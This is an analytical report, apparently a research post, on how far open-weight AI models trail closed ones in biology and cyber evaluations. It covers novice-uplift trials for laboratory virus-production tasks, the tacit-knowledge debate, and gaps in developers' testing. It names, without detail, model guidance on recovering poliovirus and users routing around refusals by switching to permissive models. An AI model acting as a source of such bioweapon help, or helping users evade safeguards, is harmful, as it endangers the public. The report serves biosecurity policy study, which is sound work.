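The lag is clearest on DNA planning. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, refused nothing and scored about 20 points higher than either Qwen3.5 or Kimi K2.5, the two open-weight models, which came out in early 2026. Open-weight models therefore trailed by at least eight months on this task, unless an untested one had reached Claude Sonnet 4's level sooner.

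The other tasks don't confirm such a long lag. On robot programming, the open-weight scores have standard errors of 11 to 13 points, and Kimi K2.5 tied with the newer GPT-5.4. On the dual-use task, Qwen3.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 and trailed only Gemini 3.1 Pro, released at about the same time. Four of the six closed models refused all or nearly all of that task, so nobody knows how well they would have done.

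Every model outscored the median human expert on every task. The experts had a doctorate in biology or equivalent industry experience, and had used Python for at least two years. Nine to thirteen experts attempted each task, with up to five hours to complete it and no help from AI.

The average expert score is a poor guide to what an expert can do. On DNA planning, Kimi K2.5 scored 75%, higher than seven of the twelve experts, and Qwen3.5 scored 76%, higher than eleven. If the experts' mean was 33%, about seven of them must have scored close to zero, while the other five did about as well as the open-weight models or better. Liu and colleagues found programming errors in several submissions and note that a biologist would normally use a ready-made design program instead of writing code. The baseline may therefore reflect programming skill as much as knowledge of biology.

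### Short and long tasks in cybersecurity

The tasks in these two studies are short compared with a research project. The best measurement of how the lag changes on longer work is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, and a smaller number of simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

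| Open-weight model | Short tasks | 32-step simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6: 4 months | As far as Claude Opus 4.5: just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5: 5 months | Behind Claude Sonnet 4.5: at least 7 months |

Both open-weight models were further behind on the long attack. AISI considers this result weaker than the one for short tasks because it used fewer simulations, although its other simulations gave broadly similar results. AISI also did not tune its setup to the open-weight models, so its results may slightly overstate both lags.

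GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so the difference between four months and seven may depend on a few difficult steps. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan.

The result is hard to apply to biology mainly because it is unclear why GLM-5.2 stalled. A long biological analysis also requires an agent to write code, keep track of files and recover from errors for hours. If GLM-5.2 stalled because it is weak at such work, it should have similar trouble in biology, but if it did not know how to break into a certain kind of system, the result is irrelevant to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

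### Why a wider gap need not mean a longer lag

Long tasks widen the gap in scores even when the lag in months stays the same. Suppose a closed model completes 99% of steps correctly, an open-weight model completes 97%, and one error ruins the whole task:

| Steps in the task | Closed model | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 2 points |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 17 points |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 39 points |

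If the best closed model four months earlier also completed 97% of steps, it would also have scored 22% on the 50-step task, so the open-weight model would be four months behind whether the task has one step or fifty. The lag would be longer on long tasks only if open-weight models are weaker at something that short tasks barely test, such as noticing an earlier mistake. AISI's comparison is valuable because it gives the lag in months instead of points.

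### Long tasks in harmless biology

Several biology tests use longer tasks, but they report the gap between open-weight and closed models in points. They cover harmless subjects such as gene activity and brain scans, so refusals should affect the results less than they did for RAND and SecureBio.

Open-weight models do about as well as closed ones on Koch, Wassie and colleagues' *BixBench3* (2026), in which agents reproduce the results of 20 published studies from the raw data. The average attempt took 6.8 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 48% of the results, the open-weight Kimi K3 47%, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both 46%. Claude Opus 5 reproduced 41%, partly because it put some results in the wrong format. Open-weight models therefore don't always trail on long tasks. But the instructions specified the methods, so the test mostly measures whether a model can carry out someone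 else's plan.

The spread between models is also modest on the 97 analyses in *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026). Twelve models scored between 43% and 57% without feedback. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, and Grok 4.3, also a closed model, scored lowest. The open-weight MiniMax-M3 scored one point less than Gemini 3.1 Pro at a twelfth of the cost. Every model, open-weight or closed, did worse on steps that built on its own earlier answers.

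Open-weight models fall further behind closed ones when they must work out the method themselves. In *NIBench*, Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 56 brain-imaging tasks with and without a written procedure. Without the procedure, the best closed score fell from 99.4% to 94.9% and the best open-weight score fell from 84.5% to 65.8%, so the gap grew from 15 points to 29. The three best open-weight models lost an average of 61 points on analyses with several steps, compared with 14 on single operations.

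These figures probably exaggerate the weakness of open-weight models as a group, because Zhong and colleagues ran theirs on local machines, and their highest-scoring one, with 122 billion weights, was far smaller than Kimi K3. OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro, which gives agents little guidance on method, offers some evidence that larger open-weight models also trail. According to *Five Things*, GLM-5.2 ranked very low on it, while GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 28.7%. These two models were only two points apart on BixBench3. OpenAI wrote GeneBench-Pro and published the ranking, so an independent test would be more convincing.

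*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between answering a question and doing the research to answer it. Eight models had to predict the findings of 25 new biomedical studies from memory, then find the public data and analyse it.

| | Open-weight | Closed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, from memory | 26% | 40% | 14 points |
| Average, with data and tools | 70% | 89% | 19 points |
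| Best model, from memory | 26.7% | 50.7% | 24 points |
| Best model, with data and tools | 81.3% | 94.7% | 13 points |

Tools widened the average gap between open-weight and closed models but narrowed the gap between the best of each. That gap narrowed partly because the best closed models passed nearly every task and had little room to improve. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, still failed about three and a half times as often as the best closed models. The averages depend on which models the researchers chose, and their open-weight group included a small model with 27 billion weights. The test had only 25 tasks, so neither change is firm evidence of how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

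Reliability may also matter more on long tasks than average scores suggest. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) reports that the strongest open-weight models often produced workable analyses, but gave less consistent results than closed models and more often failed to deliver the final file. A question-and-answer test would not detect this unreliability.

The evidence suggests that question-and-answer tests understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones on long biology tasks where the agent has to choose the method. If biology resembles cybersecurity, the tests understate the lag by perhaps two or three months, but that estimate is based on two open-weight models and a few simulated attacks. BixBench3 shows no sign of a longer lag when the agent is given a sound procedure. Testers could measure the lag in months by running closed models from late 2025 on the same long biology tasks and seeing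 which ones Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 match.

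## What the scores show about help with misuse

A high biology score shows that a model can answer hard written questions, but not that it helps a person do real work better than a search engine would. Two trials published in February 2026 measured that help directly. Novices with closed models answered several times as many written questions correctly as novices with only the internet, but they were no more likely to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks. The best open-weight models now score higher on some tests than the closed models in those trials did, so they can probably give novices similar help with written problems. The evidence that models help in a laboratory is weak for both open and closed models.

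### From a score to uplift

Suppose a beginner's cell cultures keep dying and a model could explain why. To benefit, the beginner has to ask the right question, recognise the correct explanation among any wrong suggestions, and have the skill and equipment to act on it. Even then, the model has provided uplift only if the beginner would not have found the answer elsewhere. The table shows which of these steps each kind of study covers.

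| Step | WMDP, LAB-Bench and VCT | Computer-based trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can produce the right answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user asks the right question | No, the test writers supply it | Partly, since participants can paste in the test question | Yes |
| The user recognises a right answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user can act on it | No | Only for work on a computer | Yes |
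| The user could not have got it elsewhere | Barely | Yes, by comparison with an internet-only group | Yes, by the same comparison |

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is relevant to the last step only because SecureBio removed questions that people without virology training could answer by searching the web.

A rough formula shows how the steps combine. Let m be the chance that a model gives the right answer to a well-put question, and let q, r and d be the chances that the user asks it well, recognises the answer and carries it out. If b is the user's chance of success with the internet alone, then

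uplift = (m × q × r × d) / b

A benchmark measures only m. Suppose m is 65% for a closed model and 60% for an open-weight one, q and r are both 70%, d is 30% and b is 8%. Users then succeed 9.6% of the time with the closed model and 8.8% with the open-weight model, so the uplift is 1.2 and 1.1 respectively. The models' scores differ by five percentage points, but their users' success rates differ by less than one. In practice, people also try again after a failure and get partial help, so the formula is only a guide.

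If m is close to zero, the model can't help anyone, however skilled. Ho and Berg therefore treat a low score as good evidence that a model adds little risk, but call a high score "highly ambiguous".

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a physical laboratory, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

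The tasks used a benign virus to model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core steps, in order, were to grow human cells, join pieces of DNA and make the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence, too few to show whether models help or hinder. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

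The models may have helped with parts of the work. Of the participants with models, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant (79.7% against 62.5%), although people who stay to the end may differ from those who drop out. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step.

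Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from lowering the chance of success to more than doubling it, but they put the probability that models help at all at about 85%. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the earlier results, it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

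The models' advice failed most clearly on joining the DNA. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but chose the right ones about as often, because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Joe Torres, a senior author on the study, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

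People who used the models heavily were no more successful at growing cells than people who used them lightly. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, reports much larger gains on written and programming tasks. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, including graduates in English, film and psychology, answered questions from VCT, LAB-Bench and four other tests. They alternated between having access to models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, worked on longer tasks that allowed up to 13 hours.

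Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, about three and a half times the starting level. The 4.16-fold gain that the researchers report is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.053. Multiplying these by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%.

The table shows the results Zhang and colleagues state for the tests most relevant here, including SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) and Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT). A dash means they give the figure only in a chart or not at all.

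| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| MBCT | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| DNA planning (ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |

Novices with models beat the experts on VCT and HPCT. But on MBCT, which covers routine laboratory techniques, they scored only about half as high as a model alone. The gap arose somewhere between asking the question and choosing an answer. About 83% of participants tried to check what the models told them, and around half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. On one VCT question, a participant found that Claude and Gemini disagreed about whether water was suitable for one step, and had to look it up.

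Hindustan Times compares the novices' 28% on VCT with scores of 55% to 61% for models working alone. This overstates how far the novices fell short of the models they used, because the higher scores belong to "the latest models" in 2026, and the novices used models from 2025. They sent a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6% in SecureBio's own tests, and they also used o3, which scored 43.8%. These scores suggest a gap of 10 to 16 points rather than about 30, though the comparison is approximate because the novices answered only 60 of the 322 questions.

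The models' safeguards seem to have been a minor obstacle. Nearly 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. However, Zhang and colleagues had a language model look for such signs in participants' written comments, so they would have missed anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it.

Earlier trials had found much less uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two of them. In OpenAI's trial with 100 participants, GPT-4 provided at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement over the internet. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a model. The later models were more capable, but the tasks also differed, and models are better suited to questions with fixed answers than to open-ended plans.

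### Why both results can hold

Someone who answers a test question can copy the model's answer and stop. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In a laboratory, if someone uses a wrong DNA sequence from a model, the experiment fails, and a beginner may not be able to tell whether the sequence or their own technique was at fault.

VCT's all-or-nothing marking also magnifies the gain. If a question has seven statements and errors are independent, the novices' score of 5.1% without models corresponds to judging about 65% of single statements correctly, and their score of 27.7% with models corresponds to about 83%. An increase of just over a quarter in accuracy on single statements would therefore raise the score more than fivefold.

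The largest possible ratio was smaller for the laboratory tasks. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, so even perfect help could not have made success at that task more than 1.8 times as likely.

The two main estimates also use different scales. Hong and colleagues' 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, while Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which is always further from 1. For example, the improvement in growing cells was 1.25 as a ratio of success rates but about 1.8 as a ratio of odds. At a starting accuracy of 5%, the lower end of Zhang and colleagues' interval (2.63) corresponds to a 2.4-fold rise in accuracy. This is slightly below the upper end of the laboratory estimate, so the results don't strictly conflict. But Chan and colleagues advise against comparing estimates of this kind directly, because the studies measure such different work.

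The simplest reading is that models from 2025 helped novices a lot in finding answers, but gave modest and uncertain help with the laboratory work. Later models may also do better in the laboratory. Torres says newer ones seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences, which was one of the main failures in the trial. Active Site has scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026.

### Whether the results apply to open-weight models

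The laboratory evidence on novices comes from closed models. Hong and colleagues gave participants only closed models and blocked those of other developers. Zhang and colleagues name only closed models in their text, though participants could also use a range of others. Ho and Berg mention a trial with Meta's open-weight Llama 3, but it was text-based.

Test scores suggest that the computer-based results would also hold for open-weight models. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 41.1% on HPCT and scored 49.2% on MBCT. In Reflection AI's 2026 tests, the best open-weight scores were 61.0% on HPCT and 59.3% on MBCT. The comparison probably overstates the open-weight models' lead, because Claude Opus 4 refuses most HPCT questions and may have pulled the average down. Even so, gpt-oss-120b scored 48.1% on HPCT in Meta's test, and OpenAI released the model while the laboratory trial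 was still under way.

The laboratory results may carry over less well to open-weight models, because some of them, including gpt-oss and Beam, accept only text. About 60% of Hong and colleagues' participants who had access to models uploaded images for them to analyse. This limitation may not matter much, because people who uploaded more images were no better at growing cells.

A laboratory trial to measure the difference in uplift between open-weight and closed models would be expensive. If an open-weight model gave half the benefit that closed models appeared to give in growing cells, researchers would need more than 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly nine or ten times as many as in Active Site's trial. Laboratory trials are therefore unlikely to show how far open-weight models trail in uplift. A computer-based trial could do so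 more cheaply, but only for written tasks.

### What developers' own tests leave out

Before these trials appeared, Ho and Berg concluded that developers' biology tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Developers described most of their other tests so briefly that outsiders could not judge them.

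In its trial of Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic did not say what range of scores was possible. Ho and Berg doubt that the need to protect dangerous information explains omissions of this kind, though some secrecy does serve that purpose. They also note that developers have an incentive to test too little, since a worrying result would oblige them to add safeguards.

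Ho and Berg describe two objections that existing tests did not fully address. The first is that people learn physical skill by doing, and no written test can measure it. Ho and Berg reply that expert virologists do not seem to rank skill far above other obstacles. The second objection is that a well-equipped laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. People who worry about AI can point out that many people already work in such laboratories.

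Li and colleagues, who developed WMDP, anticipated the objection about equipment. They argue that automation and outsourcing may make laboratory work easier to obtain, and that some kinds of knowledge help a person get around shortages of materials and equipment. These are reasons to keep testing knowledge, but they don't show that a high score means much while those obstacles remain.

Ho and Berg still thought that Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards, because the tests made serious help with misuse plausible and nobody could rule it out. They called for physical trials but warned that these could mislead in either direction, and both warnings apply to Active Site's trial. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But participants had only eight weeks, worked for hourly pay and could not study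 the tasks at home, while a determined person might persist for years.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Brent and McKelvey (2025), by contrast, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments understate the danger because they overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and to past efforts to write down how to produce viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and report that all three gave accurate guidance.

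If Brent and McKelvey are right, the threshold for concern is well below 2026 scores, and an open-weight model had already crossed it in 2024. It would then matter much less that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months on VCT. Brent and McKelvey also criticise benchmarks for overlooking the help models give people who already have some skill.

Brent and McKelvey's dialogues are evidence of what a model can say. Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could judge the replies, and a novice may fail at both. The explosives case shows that an untrained person can learn difficult chemistry from written sources, but mistakes may be more likely to ruin work with cells and viruses than work with chemicals.

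*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, makes the opposing case. She studies the history of weapons programmes, and her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. The production plant had detailed protocols and samples but took five years to succeed. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the institute that designed the weapon came to work beside them, and adapting the protocol to the new site took three years of experiments.

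On this view, a model could not pass on all know-how as tips, because some of it belongs to individuals who may be unaware of what they do, and some to teams, which lose it when they split up. A user without basic training also can't tell when a model's instructions are wrong. Most assessments consider only the early stages of making a weapon, but programmes often failed at later stages or at fitting the stages together.

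The Soviet example is a demanding comparison because the plant was trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, while Brent and McKelvey's test case involves only laboratory work. The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks, and a model could help a good deal with one but little with the other.

Active Site's results give each side some support. Researchers had expected novices to struggle to grow cells, because people usually learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like from a mentor. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded anyway, which fits Brent and McKelvey's view that know-how is a weaker barrier than assessors suppose. Joining DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expected, even with models, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would predict. But at least some of the trouble with joining DNA came from wrong answers rather than poor technique,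 and better models could remove that difficulty.

### From lag to risk

In 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI tightened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. The concern about open-weight models is that they now match those models' scores but have no enforceable safeguards, so the ability that prompted the precaution is available without it.

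The companies' decisions in 2025 reflected uncertainty. Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4 that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 is its category for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. If a company thought there was a 20% chance that a model gave that much help, an equally capable open-weight model with a matching score still has about a 20% chance of doing so.

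Active Site's trial has since tested Claude Opus 4 and similar models, without their safety filters, with novices. The result makes it less likely that a typical novice would get very large uplift in a laboratory, but it is little evidence about people with training. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might be more likely to get uplift. Anthropic found that its later models helped specialists with doctorates write better protocols faster, although every protocol still contained an error that would make the experiment fail. Chan and colleagues expect modest improvements to matter more for organised groups, which can combine skills and equipment. Such groups are also better able to run the largest open-weight models.

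Whether open-weight models have caught up with the closed models of 2025 depends on the task. Steph Guerra of RAND says the open-weight models her team studied had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. On written troubleshooting, the best open-weight models of 2026 score above most published results for closed models from mid-2025. But on SecureBio's robot-programming task, two open-weight models from early 2026 scored well below the older Claude Opus 4. Closed models have also improved since, so their safeguards still restrict access to capabilities that open-weight models lack. By most estimates of the lag, that protection lasts for months.

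Refusals by closed models protect much less against misuse of abilities that open-weight models already have, because someone Claude refuses can ask a more permissive model such as DeepSeek-V3.1. How much that person gains depends on whether the permissive model's answers are right. Closed models' safeguards still have some value when an alternative exists. They stop people who don't think of switching, and Anthropic's monitoring has uncovered scientists whose work the company considered suspicious. Nobody has equivalent records for people who run a downloaded model at home.

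OpenAI defended releasing gpt-oss by arguing that it added little to what users could already get from other open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement on judging releases by marginal risk in this way. The argument is sound for a single release if the tests behind it are sound, but HPCT scores support the warning from Bengio and colleagues that small additions accumulate. Beam scored only 0.3 points above GLM-5.2, but the best open-weight score had risen by about 13 points since gpt-oss.

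Guerra's point that information is "one small step" on a long pathway bears more on the absolute size of the risk than on how much a model changes it. Suppose an attack has five stages that must all succeed, each with an independent 20% chance. The overall chance is 0.032%. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 60%, the overall chance triples to 0.096%, which is still less than one in a thousand. The other four stages keep the risk small, but the model still triples it unless one of those stages is impossible, for instance because the person cannot obtain a necessary material.

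Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that biological attacks are extremely rare, even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year. Having the skills evidently doesn't make people want to use them this way. The concern is that models could supply some of the skill to the few people who already have the motive, and those people may not be typical of the novices in a trial.

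The lag therefore shows only that safeguards on closed models no longer control access to most of the written biology help that prompted those safeguards in 2025. It does not show whether this has made an attack appreciably more likely, because that depends on steps that no benchmark covers. So RAND's strategy, as Guerra describes it, adds other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early and tracing attacks to their source. Screening DNA orders works the same way whether the customer used an open-weight model, a closed one or none.

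### What developers test before publishing weights

Developers of open-weight models have more reason than others to test before release, because they can't withdraw a model afterwards, but few do so thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation standards they proposed for the risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

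This finding is about how developers test, so it doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous. It does mean outsiders often have no developer's estimate of a model's risk to check. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no sign that Alibaba or DeepSeek, two of the main open-weight developers, had published anything about biological risk tests. RAND's review doesn't cover Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or Beam, which came out later.

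Outside researchers can fill only part of the gap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that there are thousands of models, with more arriving, and that testing how a model behaves after it has been altered takes a lot of computing power. Trials with people are even slower. In the six months Active Site needed to publish its results, four leading models with better biology skills came out. A laboratory trial that starts after an open-weight model's release can inform defences against misuse, but not the decision to release it.
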